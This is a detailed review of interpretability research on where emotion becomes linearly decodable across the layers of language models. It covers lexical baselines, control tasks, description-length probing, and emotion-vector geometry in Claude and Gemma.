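A probe can rely on topic instead of emotion even when the texts contain no emotion words. If most of the sad texts concern illness and most of the happy ones concern weddings, it can tell them apart by hospital vocabulary. The best protection is to pair every topic with every emotion equally often, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in the Claude study, so that the topic alone does not predict the emotion. Holding out whole topics also helps, for instance by training on 80 and testing on the other 20. Otherwise the probe can do well by learning which details go with sadness in each topic, such as changed locks in the eviction stories, even though those details would not help it with a new topic.

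Researchers who collect existing texts can't arrange topics this way, but they can choose how to split the texts into training and test sets. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses social-media posts from depressed users and a control group, with several posts per user. A probe trained on some of a user's posts can label the others correctly by recognising that person's spelling or favourite subjects. All posts by one user should therefore go in the same set, which a random split of posts doesn't ensure.

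A stricter test is to train the probe on one dataset and score it on another from a different source. Garg re-examined probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. On statements that compare the size of two numbers, wording alone predicted the answer with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy, so a probe's success there was little evidence that it had found more than wording. Garg then trained the wording classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations. Its accuracy fell to chance (0.49), while the published probes still reached 0.97. The contrast will probably be smaller for emotion, because "sobbed" is sad in every dataset and a word list will transfer too. Researchers therefore need to test both the probe and the wording baseline on the new dataset.

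A low score on the new dataset is harder to interpret, because accuracy can drop to 50% even when w still ranks the texts correctly. This can happen if all the dataset's activations are shifted by the same amount, which leaves the offset b in the wrong place. A ranking measure such as AUROC, the probability that a random sad text scores higher than a random happy one, would still be high.

Results can also depend on which model wrote the texts. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the correlation between emotion vectors and human arousal ratings was more than twice as high for stories written by Gemma as for stories written by Apertus, another open model. This held in both models that processed the stories. A finding about arousal from a single set of stories may therefore be specific to those stories.

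Researchers sometimes also leave out part of the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the emotion in short descriptions of events. They analysed only the descriptions where the model's answer agreed with the human label, which left at least 2,700 of 6,800. This makes sense for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it removes hard texts and makes every label identical to the word the model is about to produce. Scores on the selected texts therefore aren't comparable with scores on all the texts.

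### Whether layers can add information at all

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more radical objection. They argue that the natural measure of what a representation R contains about a label T is mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. With equally many sad and happy texts, H(T) is 1 bit, and a vector that settled the question for every text would carry all of it. By a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation on a text S can yield more information about T than S already contains. If different texts always produce different activations, nothing is lost either, and so

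I(T; all activations at one layer) = I(T; S)

If no layer loses information about the text, every layer contains exactly as much information about the emotion as the text does, and so does the sequence of embeddings before the first layer. A perfect probe would do equally well on all of them, so its score would measure a property of the language rather than of the network.

The argument assumes that no two texts share the same activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that this holds with probability one for standard decoder-only transformers, the type discussed here, under common assumptions about how training starts and proceeds. The proof covers even the last token's vector, and they found no two prompts that shared this vector in billions of comparisons on six models.

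Real probes score differently from layer to layer because they are far from perfect. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the plain version, but only a reader who can decrypt it can use that information. A linear probe can do very little decrypting. Its accuracy at layer 5 measures how accessible the emotion is to a weighted sum, and higher accuracy there than at layer 0 means that the layers in between have made the emotion more accessible. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading and ask for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Their own experiment illustrates the need for one. In theory, the transformer BERT must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as a table of fixed word vectors, but their estimates for BERT were higher in only five of eleven languages. They attribute this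 to limited training data.

The equality also applies to all of a layer's activations together, whereas most probes use less than that, such as a single token's vector or an average over tokens. The vector at a closing full stop, for example, can gain information about the emotion from earlier tokens through attention. Averaging the embeddings discards word order, so "not sad but happy" and "not happy but sad" have identical average embeddings, but their average activations at layer 5 can differ. A rise in such a probe's accuracy over the first few layers can therefore mean that the vector it reads has gained information about the emotion, that existing information has become easier for the probe to use, or both.

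### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of accessibility that counts the effort a probe needs. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without a probe, at one bit per label if there are two equally likely classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For K classes, the total length is

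L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label | activation)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later texts. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one at 0.85 costs 0.23 bits.

In an invented example, 1,600 labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. After the first block, a probe on one layer typically gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and encoding all the labels takes 593 bits. For a probe on another layer, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.85, and encoding takes 882 bits. Both probes do equally well on the last block, but the first improved with far fewer examples.

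Code length can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's embedding layer, a neural-network probe scored 96.3% on random control tags and only 93.7% on the real ones, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. In another experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's lower layer with a version whose weights above the embeddings were random. On parts of speech, the trained layer reached 97.8% accuracy with a code of 192 kilobits, and the random one reached 95.7% with a code of 294 kilobits.

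Code length is a good reply to the objection that all layers contain the same information, because it measures how much the probe still has to learn. It doesn't separate emotion from vocabulary, because a short list of sad and happy words is also easy to learn. The researcher therefore needs the code length of the lexical baselines as well.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example, the 2,000 texts introduced at the beginning cover 100 topics, and the probe's input is the average activation over all tokens. The researcher also has 400 new texts without emotion words.

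| Invented results | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 5 | 86% |
| TF-IDF, same texts | 80% |
| Control task with one random label per topic | 64% |
| Probe on texts without emotion words | 74% |
| TF-IDF on texts without emotion words | 66% |

The probe scores 86% on the emotion labels and 64% on arbitrary topic labels, so its selectivity is 22 points. Memorising topics is therefore unlikely to explain the whole score, but the gap doesn't show whether the probe relies on emotion or on vocabulary.

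The probe scores six points higher than TF-IDF on the same 400 texts. The researcher can compare the texts that only one of the two classifiers labels correctly. Suppose the probe alone is right on 40 and TF-IDF alone on 16. If neither were better, each would be right on about 28 of those 56, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so 40 is unlikely to be luck. The probe has access to something that a word list fitted to 1,600 texts lacks, which may be context or information about synonyms in the embedding table. If averaged embeddings scored 85%, synonyms would be the more likely explanation. Garg's formula would show the probe closing 30% of the gap between TF-IDF and a 100% ceiling, but only 7% of the gap between the embeddings and that ceiling.

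The probe's score drops by 12 points, to 74%, on texts without emotion words. The probe probably relied on those words for part of its score, although texts without them may also be harder in general. Its 74% is well above chance but eight points above TF-IDF, which still reaches 66% from words like "funeral" and "trembling". Only those eight points suggest that the probe has found more than a word list, and here too the researcher would need the embedding-table score before attributing them to the layers. Matched texts, which express different emotions in nearly the same words, are a stronger test.

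### A checklist for claims about early layers

These questions concern only what a probe can read. Finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention, such as erasing the direction.

- Which model, layer, fraction of depth and token position does the claim concern, and does "layer 0" mean the embeddings?
- Did the researchers test on topics, authors or datasets that were absent from training, and did they keep the texts that the model itself got wrong?
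- How do TF-IDF and averaged token embeddings score on exactly the same texts?
- If the probe reads a single token, how does it score on the same network with random layers?
- Does the control task attach its random labels to something that recurs, such as a word or a topic?
- Does the probe still beat the lexical baselines on texts without emotion words, and on texts whose wording and emotion disagree?
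- Are the differences between layers larger than chance would produce in a test set of that size?

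## Classifiers trained layer by layer

Three research groups have trained emotion probes on the 28-layer LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, and their best layers differ. Bollepally and colleagues got their highest accuracy at layer 11 (39% of depth). Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, got theirs at layer 14 (50%). Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, got theirs at layer 8 (29%) when the model read a bare text, and at layer 17 (61%) when the prompt also asked which emotion the text expressed. The best layer therefore varies even within one model, depending on which token the probe reads, which emotions it has to tell apart, and what the model is about to write.

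### Averages over a whole text

Bollepally and colleagues took 400 short descriptions for each of ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues, a crowdsourced collection of conversations about emotional situations. They averaged the activations over each description and trained one logistic regression on the embeddings and one on each layer. They chose the layer by cross-validation on four fifths of the descriptions, so the remaining 800 did not affect the choice.

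| Classifier | Accuracy on the 800 held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Layer 11, trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Averaged token embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Layer 11, most weights near or at zero | 60.9% |
| Layer 11 | 63.6% |

A classifier that only counts words closed 83% of the gap between chance and the best probe's performance. This isn't surprising, because the writers often named the feeling, with words such as "scared" or "thankful". The embedding table did no better than the word counts, so information about which words are similar, such as "wept" and "sobbed", seems to have helped little on these texts.

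The layers therefore added about nine percentage points of accuracy, or some 73 of the 800 texts, well beyond sampling error. Accuracy was roughly level from layer 8 to layer 17, so the model had made most of the gain by layer 8, 29% of the way through its layers. This is good evidence that emotion is easier to read from the first layers' output than from the words alone, but weaker evidence that those layers use context, because the MLPs alone could make a single word's associations easier for a linear probe to read.

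Accuracy also varies widely between pairs of emotions, which the ten-way score doesn't show. Probes trained on one pair at a time separated sad from hopeful texts with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for TF-IDF. For afraid and terrified, the probe reached 60.3% and TF-IDF 61.4%, where chance is 50%. Sad and hopeful is the closer of these pairs to sad and happy, and TF-IDF classifies most of its texts correctly using only word counts.

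Even at the best depth, the emotions don't form tidy clusters. Bollepally and colleagues divided the scatter between emotions by the scatter among texts about the same emotion. The ratio rose from 0.028 at the embeddings to 0.086 at layer 13 (46% of depth), so the scatter within emotions was still more than eleven times the scatter between them. A hyperplane can still separate the emotions well because it needs only a few directions in which they differ reliably.

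Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also averaged activations, but trained only pairwise probes. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to choose the emotion in Reddit comments from a list, kept the comments that the model labelled correctly, and trained one logistic regression for every pair of emotions. In Gemma, mean accuracy was above 90% at every layer and highest at layer 20 of 42 (48% depth). In Mistral, it ranged from about 55% to about 89% and peaked at layer 27 of 32 (84% depth).

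Classifier accuracy above 90% after Gemma's first layer or two is about what one would expect if the comments contained obvious clues. This is likely because the analysis used only comments that the model had labelled correctly, which were 19.4% of the total for Gemma and 13.7% for Mistral. Those were probably the easy ones, such as a "thank you" labelled as gratitude. Choi and Weber's main analysis has no lexical baseline to check this.

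Mistral's early scores are harder to explain, because averages over similar comments should preserve the same clues. The probe may have scored poorly because Mistral's early activations are small and nobody rescaled them. The penalty on large weights would then lower the score even if the information was there.

Choi and Weber then treated each pair's accuracy as a distance, drew a two-dimensional map of the emotions at every layer, and compared the maps with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was statistically significant at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, but at only 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of the last 14. It was significant at 34 of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's 80 layers, mostly late ones.

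The comments that the models misclassified are more informative about how activations change with depth. Their activations lay near the boundary between the emotion that human annotators chose and the one that the model gave, slightly closer to the annotators' choice in early layers and to the model's answer in late ones. This suggests that early activations reflect the text and later ones reflect the answer that the model is about to give.

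### The last token before a reply

Zhang and Zhong collected about 400,000 English utterances in seven classes (six emotions and neutral). They probed two models at five depths, using only the last token.

| Depth | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (embeddings) | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 72.1% |
| 75% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 76.7% | 78.8% |

If every input ends in the same chat-formatting token, the probe can't beat chance (14.3%) at the embeddings, just as it can't when every input ends in a full stop. The score therefore doesn't conflict with the 54.5% that Bollepally and colleagues got from the same model by averaging the embeddings of all the words.

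By layer 7 of the LLaMA model, attention had carried over enough information for the probe to score within four points of its best. This is a strong result for an early layer, but Zhang and Zhong's probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer, so its accuracy doesn't show that the classes are linearly separable. The labels also come from a language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrote or invented many of the texts, including 77% of those for fear. Texts that a model has written to sound frightened may be easy to sort by vocabulary, and Zhang and Zhong didn't run a word-based classifier to check this.

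Tak and colleagues applied linear probes to the last token of prompts in ten models, with each prompt written so that the next word would be the name of an emotion. In the 16-layer LLaMA-3.2-1B, probe accuracy levelled off by layer 10 (63% of depth), and it rose similarly towards the middle layers in the other models. They conclude that the models largely determine the emotion in the middle layers.

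The attention patterns may explain why the early scores were lower. In the first layers, the last token attended mainly to punctuation and other formal elements. It first attended to emotionally important words at layer 9. A weak score at layer 4 may therefore mean only that the information had not yet reached the last token, while the vectors at "funeral" or "wonderful" already carried it.

Tak and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe with one hidden layer, which did considerably better than a linear one in the early layers. They take this to mean that emotion is present there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The improvement may also arise because non-linear probes can memorise more, as Hewitt and Liang showed with control tasks for parts of speech. Without a control task on the emotion data, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

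The writers of the texts had also rated their own experiences on several scales, including how pleasant the event was, which bears directly on valence. Tak and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict these ratings. The regressions failed in the early layers and worked well in the late layers. This result again concerns only the last token, but it makes an early, linear valence signal at that position less likely.

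### What the prompt asks for

Maheswaran and Desarkar tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They trained linear probes for six emotions on the last token's representation in five models, using several text datasets and four prompts. The first prompt was the text alone. The second added a short question about the emotion, the third added a longer instruction with the same purpose, and the fourth added a question with two worked examples.

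The paper's layer 0 must be the output of the first layer. With the fourth prompt, most inputs end in the same colon, so a classifier trained on the final token's embedding would do little better than chance. Accuracy at layer 0 was already 29% on one balanced collection, where chance is 17%. The depths below count how many of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 32 layers have run.

| Texts and prompt | 3% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
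|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, bare text | 49% | 57% | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| Tweets, short question | 44% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 79% |
| Tweets, longer instruction | 48% | 56% | 58% | 54% | 56% |
| Tweets, question with two examples | 43% | 56% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Personal events, bare text | 36% | 65% | 69% | 69% | 72% |
| Personal events, emotion words masked | 35% | 57% | 63% | 64% | 65% |

The probe did best on bare tweets after four layers and then got slightly worse, but when a short question was added to the tweet, it kept improving and peaked at 81% after 26 layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar explain this by saying that a model keeps emotional information at the last token if predicting the next word requires it. When the next word just continues the tweet, later layers replace part of that information with information more useful for the prediction.

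This probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain the results for the longer instruction. That prompt also asks for the emotion, but its scores look like those for bare tweets. Length alone can't be the reason, because the prompt with two examples is almost exactly as long and its scores keep rising. Something about the wording matters, but the experiment doesn't identify what. Tak and colleagues report that changing the wording didn't affect their results, though all their prompts were meant to produce an emotion word next.

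The early scores should also be compared with a higher baseline than one in six. Since 35% of the test tweets are labeled joy, a classifier that always predicts "joy" would be right 35% of the time. The probe on bare tweets scored 49% after one layer and only eight points higher at its best. The last token in this setup is part of the tweet, so some of the 49% may come from the last word alone.

Masking explicit emotion words, such as "happy" or "angry", in the descriptions of personal events lowered accuracy by six points a quarter of the way through the layers. Most of the signal therefore didn't depend on those words, although the text would still have contained words such as "funeral" that suggest an emotion without naming it.

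On a collection of everyday dialogues, the bare-text probe reached 100% accuracy in the 8B model from layer 17 (53%) onwards, but never exceeded 75% in the 3B model or 71% in the 1B model. Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the difference to model size. However, perfect six-way accuracy on ordinary conversation is so unusual that a flaw in the data, such as near-identical dialogues in the training and test sets, seems at least as likely. It is unclear, though, why the smaller models wouldn't have benefited from such a flaw too.

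The dispute that prompted their study concerns *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* by Di Palma and colleagues (2025). Maheswaran and Desarkar say it placed emotion in the early layers and sentiment in the later ones, but Bollepally and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their own middle-layer peak. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so neither is a safe basis for a claim about early layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar did find an early peak in the 8B model when they used the same split of the tweets and the same bare-text setup as Di Palma and colleagues. With descriptions of personal events, also given as bare text, the same model peaked at 53% of depth, so an early peak for emotion depends on the texts as well.

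### Directions that carry over to other texts

Maheswaran and Desarkar also computed a direction for each emotion on one set of texts and applied it to others. They paired texts that express the emotion with texts that express a different one, subtracted the activations within each pair, and took the direction along which these differences vary most. The direction classifies a new pair correctly if the text with the emotion scores higher, so chance accuracy is 50%.

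The source texts came from a language model and contained no explicit emotion keywords. The directions transferred well in LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Emotion and test texts | Direction from the same collection | Direction from the generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness, personal events | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Sadness, personal events | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| Happiness, tweets | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Sadness, tweets | 74.5% | 79.0% |

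The right-hand column is more trustworthy, because Maheswaran and Desarkar calculated the same-collection scores by testing on new pairings of the training texts. The scores in both columns are somewhat inflated, since each comes from the layer that did best.

The transferred directions did best between layers 19 and 31 of 32. In the early layers of Gemma-2-9B, directions from different collections had low cosine similarity, and some pointed opposite ways. This result would be expected if early activations mainly reflect which words a collection uses. But the method could also produce it when a shared emotional direction exists. The method finds the direction of greatest variation among the differences, which may have nothing to do with emotion if the texts also differ strongly in topic or length. A supervised probe trained on one collection at layer 5 and tested on another would be a fairer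 test of transfer in the early layers.

### Features that describe emotion

*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) used sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation vector down into a small number of "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a short description based on the texts that activate it most.

Shu and colleagues ran 9,870 texts through three models, with a prompt that ended just before the name of the emotion, and recorded the most active features at the last token. They grouped the features by description and had GPT-4o-mini sort the groups into syntax, concepts and emotion. They counted a category as having emerged once its activity exceeded 5% of its maximum for five layers in a row. In all three models, syntax emerged first, then concepts, then emotion.

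They conclude that a probe that succeeds in the middle layers may be detecting concepts that go with an emotion, such as a death or a celebration, rather than the emotion itself. That would fit with how well word counts perform elsewhere. The 5% threshold is low, so emotion features must have been nearly inactive at this token in the early layers.

The main text gives no layer numbers for the boundaries between the phases. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, it lists features described as fear, anger and surprise in the last three layers (92 to 100% of depth), and one about emotional expression and relationships at 62%. The list includes only the features that mattered most in a later experiment, so it doesn't show where emotion features first appear.

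The prompt may also have made the features appear in later layers. When the next word will be "anger", an anger feature in the last layers may reflect that word more than the text. Reading the features at the emotional words, with no question in the prompt, could show whether some appear in earlier layers. How the features are sorted also matters, because a feature for funerals counts as a concept even if it mainly responds to grief.

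### Peak depths side by side

The table uses each paper's own layer numbers, except for Maheswaran and Desarkar's, which count the layers that have run. The other depths could therefore be off by one layer. A dash marks a score that the paper shows only in a plot.

| Study | Model | What the probe separates and reads | Accuracy near 25% of depth | Best accuracy | Depth of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
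| Bollepally and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10 emotions, average over text | – | 64% | 39% |
| Choi and Weber | Gemma-2-9B | pairs of emotions, average over input | above 90% | above 90% | 48% |
| Choi and Weber | Mistral-7B | pairs of emotions, average over input | – | 89% | 84% |
| Zhang and Zhong | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7 classes, last token | 74% | 78% | 50% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3-4B | 7 classes, last token | 64% | 80% | 75% |
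| Tak and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 13 emotions, last token, question | – | – | level from 63% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | LLaMA-3.2-3B, personal events | 6 emotions, last token, bare text | 68% | 71% | 29% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | LLaMA-3.2-3B, personal events | 6 emotions, last token, question | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | LLaMA-3.1-8B, tweets | 6 emotions, last token, bare text | 57% | 57% | 13% |
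| Maheswaran and Desarkar | LLaMA-3.1-8B, tweets | 6 emotions, last token, question | 63% | 81% | 81% |

Every score in the column for 25% of depth is far above chance, which is good evidence that emotion can be decoded early. Only the row for bare tweets has its best score in the first quarter of the layers, and its advantage over the later layers is just a few points. When papers disagree about where emotion is located, it is often because some report where it can be decoded and others report where it is decoded best.

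The choice of token explains part of the spread, since an average over all tokens includes the emotional words from the first layer, while the last token needs several layers to receive information from them. The prompt also affects the results. On the 3B model, including the question made no difference to the score a quarter of the way through the layers, but it raised the best score by eight points and moved the layer where it occurred from 29% to 61% of the model's depth.

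The choice of texts probably also shifts the layer where some scores peak. Tak and colleagues and Choi and Weber both kept texts whose label matched the model's answer, so a probe in the late layers can succeed by detecting that answer. The number of labels mainly affects how high the scores are, with 64% for ten emotions and 97.5% for sad against hopeful.

Only Bollepally and colleagues compared their probes with a word-based classifier in the main experiments. For the other studies, nobody knows how much of the probes' accuracy in early layers such a classifier would reproduce.

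### How long the signal lasts

Zhang and Zhong also asked whether a user's emotion remains readable from the model's activations while it generates a reply. They had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.2-3B generate replies of up to 512 tokens, then trained a probe to predict the emotion of the user's message from the activation at one token of the reply and that token's position. They tested the probe at positions from 0 to 400.

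Accuracy declined over the course of the reply, but the emotion stayed detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust faded faster than anger, although the two were hard to tell apart in the models' last layer. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant answers an angry or frightened user with a long, calming explanation, but acknowledges good news only briefly before moving on to other things.

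If so, the probe may be detecting the user's emotion from the reply. If a reply is reassuring, the user was probably upset. When Qwen3-32B labelled the emotion that Qwen3-4B's replies expressed, without a system prompt, its label matched the user's original emotion in 59% of cases. A classifier trained to predict the user's emotion from the reply might do better and would be the natural baseline for this experiment.

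At the 300th token of a reply, the model can still attend to every word of the user's message, so the emotion may be readable there because an attention head has just retrieved it. Blocking attention to the message after the first few tokens of the reply would test this. Without such a test, the result doesn't show that the model maintains an emotional state of its own from token to token. Zhang and Zhong also don't break the result down by layer, so it's unclear whether the early layers carry this lasting signal.

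## Emotion vectors at each depth, compared with the token-embedding table

Probe accuracies are hard to compare across studies because each study chose its own labels, texts and token. Emotion vectors allow a more uniform comparison. Among the vectors for 171 emotions, "afraid" is close to "scared" and far from "cheerful". A researcher can measure these distances at every layer, and also in the token-embedding table, before any layer has run. If the early layers work out the emotion of a passage from its context, we might expect the distances to change over those layers.

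### The map in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main axes of the map are the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors themselves, rather than of neutral texts. The vectors vary most along the first component, u₁. Each emotion e has a position on each component, for example

p_e = v_e · u₁

Researchers compare the positions with human ratings of valence and arousal only after this calculation, which uses neither. Sofroniew and colleagues used ratings that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. According to figures Hollowell quotes from the Claude study, positions on the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. The two components accounted for about 27% and 14% of the variance.

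A high correlation of this kind means that valence is the largest difference among the emotions, not just one that a probe can detect. A low correlation is much less informative, because valence could lie along the third component, or across several, and a probe might still detect it perfectly.

Researchers use representational similarity analysis to compare the full set of emotion vectors at two layers. They compute the cosine between every pair of the 171 vectors at one layer, which gives 171 × 170 / 2 = 14,535 numbers, and do the same at the other layer. Then they measure how closely the two lists agree. A score of 1 means that the emotions have the same arrangement relative to one another at both layers. The score depends only on the angles between vectors at the same layer, so it can be high even if the two layers use different directions.

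Sofroniew and colleagues compared fourteen layers of Claude this way and found the arrangement fairly stable from the early-middle layers on. They didn't compare these layers with the token-embedding table, and nobody outside Anthropic can do so without the model's weights. The Claude results therefore don't show how much of the arrangement was already present in the token embeddings.

### The same measurements in Gemma 2 27B

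Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google had not trained to act as an assistant. At layer 31 of 46 (67% of depth), the first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72, and the second explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude's 0.81 may be due to chance.

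He then computed the same measures at every layer and for the embedding table. In the table below, the neighbours column shows how many of an emotion's ten closest emotions are also among its ten closest at layer 31. Two random sets of ten would share 0.6 emotions on average.

| Layers | Depth | Similarity to layer 31 | Shared neighbours | Variance on first component | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
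| Embedding table | before any layer | 0.882 | – | 23% | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0–24% | 0.887 | 6.9 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 26–46% | 0.898 | 7.1 | 35% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 48–57% | 0.978 | 8.8 | 29% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 59–74% | 0.999 | 9.8 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 76–87% | 0.998 | 9.6 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 89–98% | 0.949 | 8.5 | 32% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The first quarter of the model (layers 0 to 11) adds almost nothing to averaged word vectors by these measures. Between the token-embedding table and these layers, the valence correlation goes from 0.48 to 0.47 and similarity to layer 31 from 0.882 to 0.887. Most of the change comes around the middle of the network, between layers 22 and 26, where similarity rises to 0.98.

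Hollowell also tested whether the layer 31 map holds outside Claude's fiction. He correlated the readings of each pair of vectors over 831,703 tokens of ordinary documents, and these correlations closely matched the cosines between the vectors (r = 0.907). The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it may reflect geometry more than emotion. If activations varied equally in every direction, the readings of two vectors would correlate at exactly their cosine, whatever the documents were about.

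### What a vector built from the table contains

Hollowell's table vectors average the stored embeddings of all tokens in a story from the 50th on, so they have a simple form. Let f_e(w) be the average share of token w in the stories about emotion e, let f̄(w) be its average share over all emotions, and let E(w) be its embedding. Before any cleaning, the vector is

v_e = Σ_w [ f_e(w) − f̄(w) ] · E(w)

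If "trembling" makes up 0.2% of the tokens in frightened stories and 0.05% in the average story, it adds 0.0015 times its embedding to the fear vector. The vector is a list of weights for 256,000 possible tokens, compressed by the embedding table to 4,608 numbers, and it doesn't depend on word order.

The table vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.960 because Claude described afraid and scared characters in nearly the same vocabulary. It had to avoid both words in these stories, so the cosine does not measure the similarity of the words themselves. At layer 31 the cosine is 0.987. For "joyful" and "happy", it is 0.916 in the table and 0.977 at layer 31.

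Emotions also form groups in the token-embedding table. Hollowell sorted the vectors into ten families with a standard clustering method and scored the agreement between groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The table's families agreed with those of layer 31 at 0.48. Even at layer 31, where the arrangement of the vectors is most stable, repeated runs of the method agreed with each other at only 0.69 on average and 0.47 in the worst case, so the boundaries between families are not sharp.

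Older work makes the valence result unsurprising. Hollowell cites a finding from Hollis and Westbury's *The Principals of Meaning* (2016) that valence, but not arousal, is among the main axes of static word embeddings. They analysed a skip-gram model, which learns each word's vector by predicting the words around it. A token-embedding table also learns from the contexts in which words appear, so it should encode some valence before the transformer processes any context.

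### What the flat early layers do and don't rule out

The table and the early layers can differ even though they are equally similar to layer 31, because two lists of numbers can each correlate with a third at about 0.88 and with each other at only 0.56. The early layers do change how the emotion vectors are arranged. The first component accounts for 23% of the variance in the table and 43% at layer 10 (22% of depth), its highest share in the model, but this increase doesn't bring the component closer to human valence ratings.

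The method is also one of the least sensitive to context. It averages over all tokens from the 50th on, then over 1,200 stories per emotion. If the early layers distinguish a bitter "wonderful" in one story from a sincere one in another, most of that difference disappears in the average. Only contextual effects that recur throughout the stories about an emotion can change its vector.

This probably explains why the result looks so different from Bollepally and colleagues' probe results. Their classifiers labeled single descriptions, and most of their nine-point gain over averaged embeddings had appeared by layer 8 (29% of depth). Small contextual contributions can change how individual texts are classified while barely moving the averages. The two studies also used different models and texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

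### Arousal

Arousal seems to behave differently. Its correlation with the second component rises from 0.18 in the token-embedding table to 0.67 at layer 31, and Hollowell concludes that the network's layers have to construct the representation of arousal.

The token-embedding table's correlation of 0.18 was measured on only 45 emotions, so the true value could easily be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.4. Hollowell later repeated the test in six models with two larger sets of ratings, covering 161 and 126 of the emotions. The table's correlations were even lower, between 0.00 and 0.09, so the low value was not an accident of the original ratings.

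However, these figures only measure arousal on the second component. Before layer 27, arousal correlates more strongly with the first or third component than with the second, and its correlation with the second changes sign, from −0.28 at layer 10 to +0.44 at layer 16 and −0.41 at layer 26. At layer 26 (57% of depth), the second component alone has an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the second and third together reach 0.71. At layer 31, the corresponding figures are 0.67 and 0.75. Most of the apparent jump between these two layers therefore comes from arousal shifting onto the second component, since the two components together predict it only slightly better at layer 31.

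Nobody has reported how well the table's components together predict arousal, so part of the rise from 0.18 may have the same cause. A regression that uses many components at once predicts arousal ratings at 0.89 from the layer 31 vectors. Running the same regression on the table vectors, and scoring it on held-out emotions, would show whether arousal is missing there or only spread across components. There is some precedent for the second possibility in a 2017 study by Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud, cited by Hollowell, which recovered human ratings of affect from static word vectors.

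Hollowell also refitted the components on random subsets of 27 emotions, and the median correlation between arousal and the second component at layer 31 fell to 0.43. He uses this drop to explain why Sun and colleagues (2026), with 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal in three other models. Because the arousal axis depends on the choice of emotions and on depth, he doesn't count arousal as a successful replication of the Claude result.

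### Six models from one family

In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell ran the same stories through base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The table gives results for the base models. "Cleaned" vectors are those from which the directions that vary most in neutral dialogues were removed.

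| Correlation with human ratings | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, embedding table, raw | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Valence, embedding table, cleaned | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Valence, two thirds of depth, cleaned | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Arousal, embedding table, raw | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Arousal, embedding table, cleaned | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Arousal, two thirds of depth, cleaned | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

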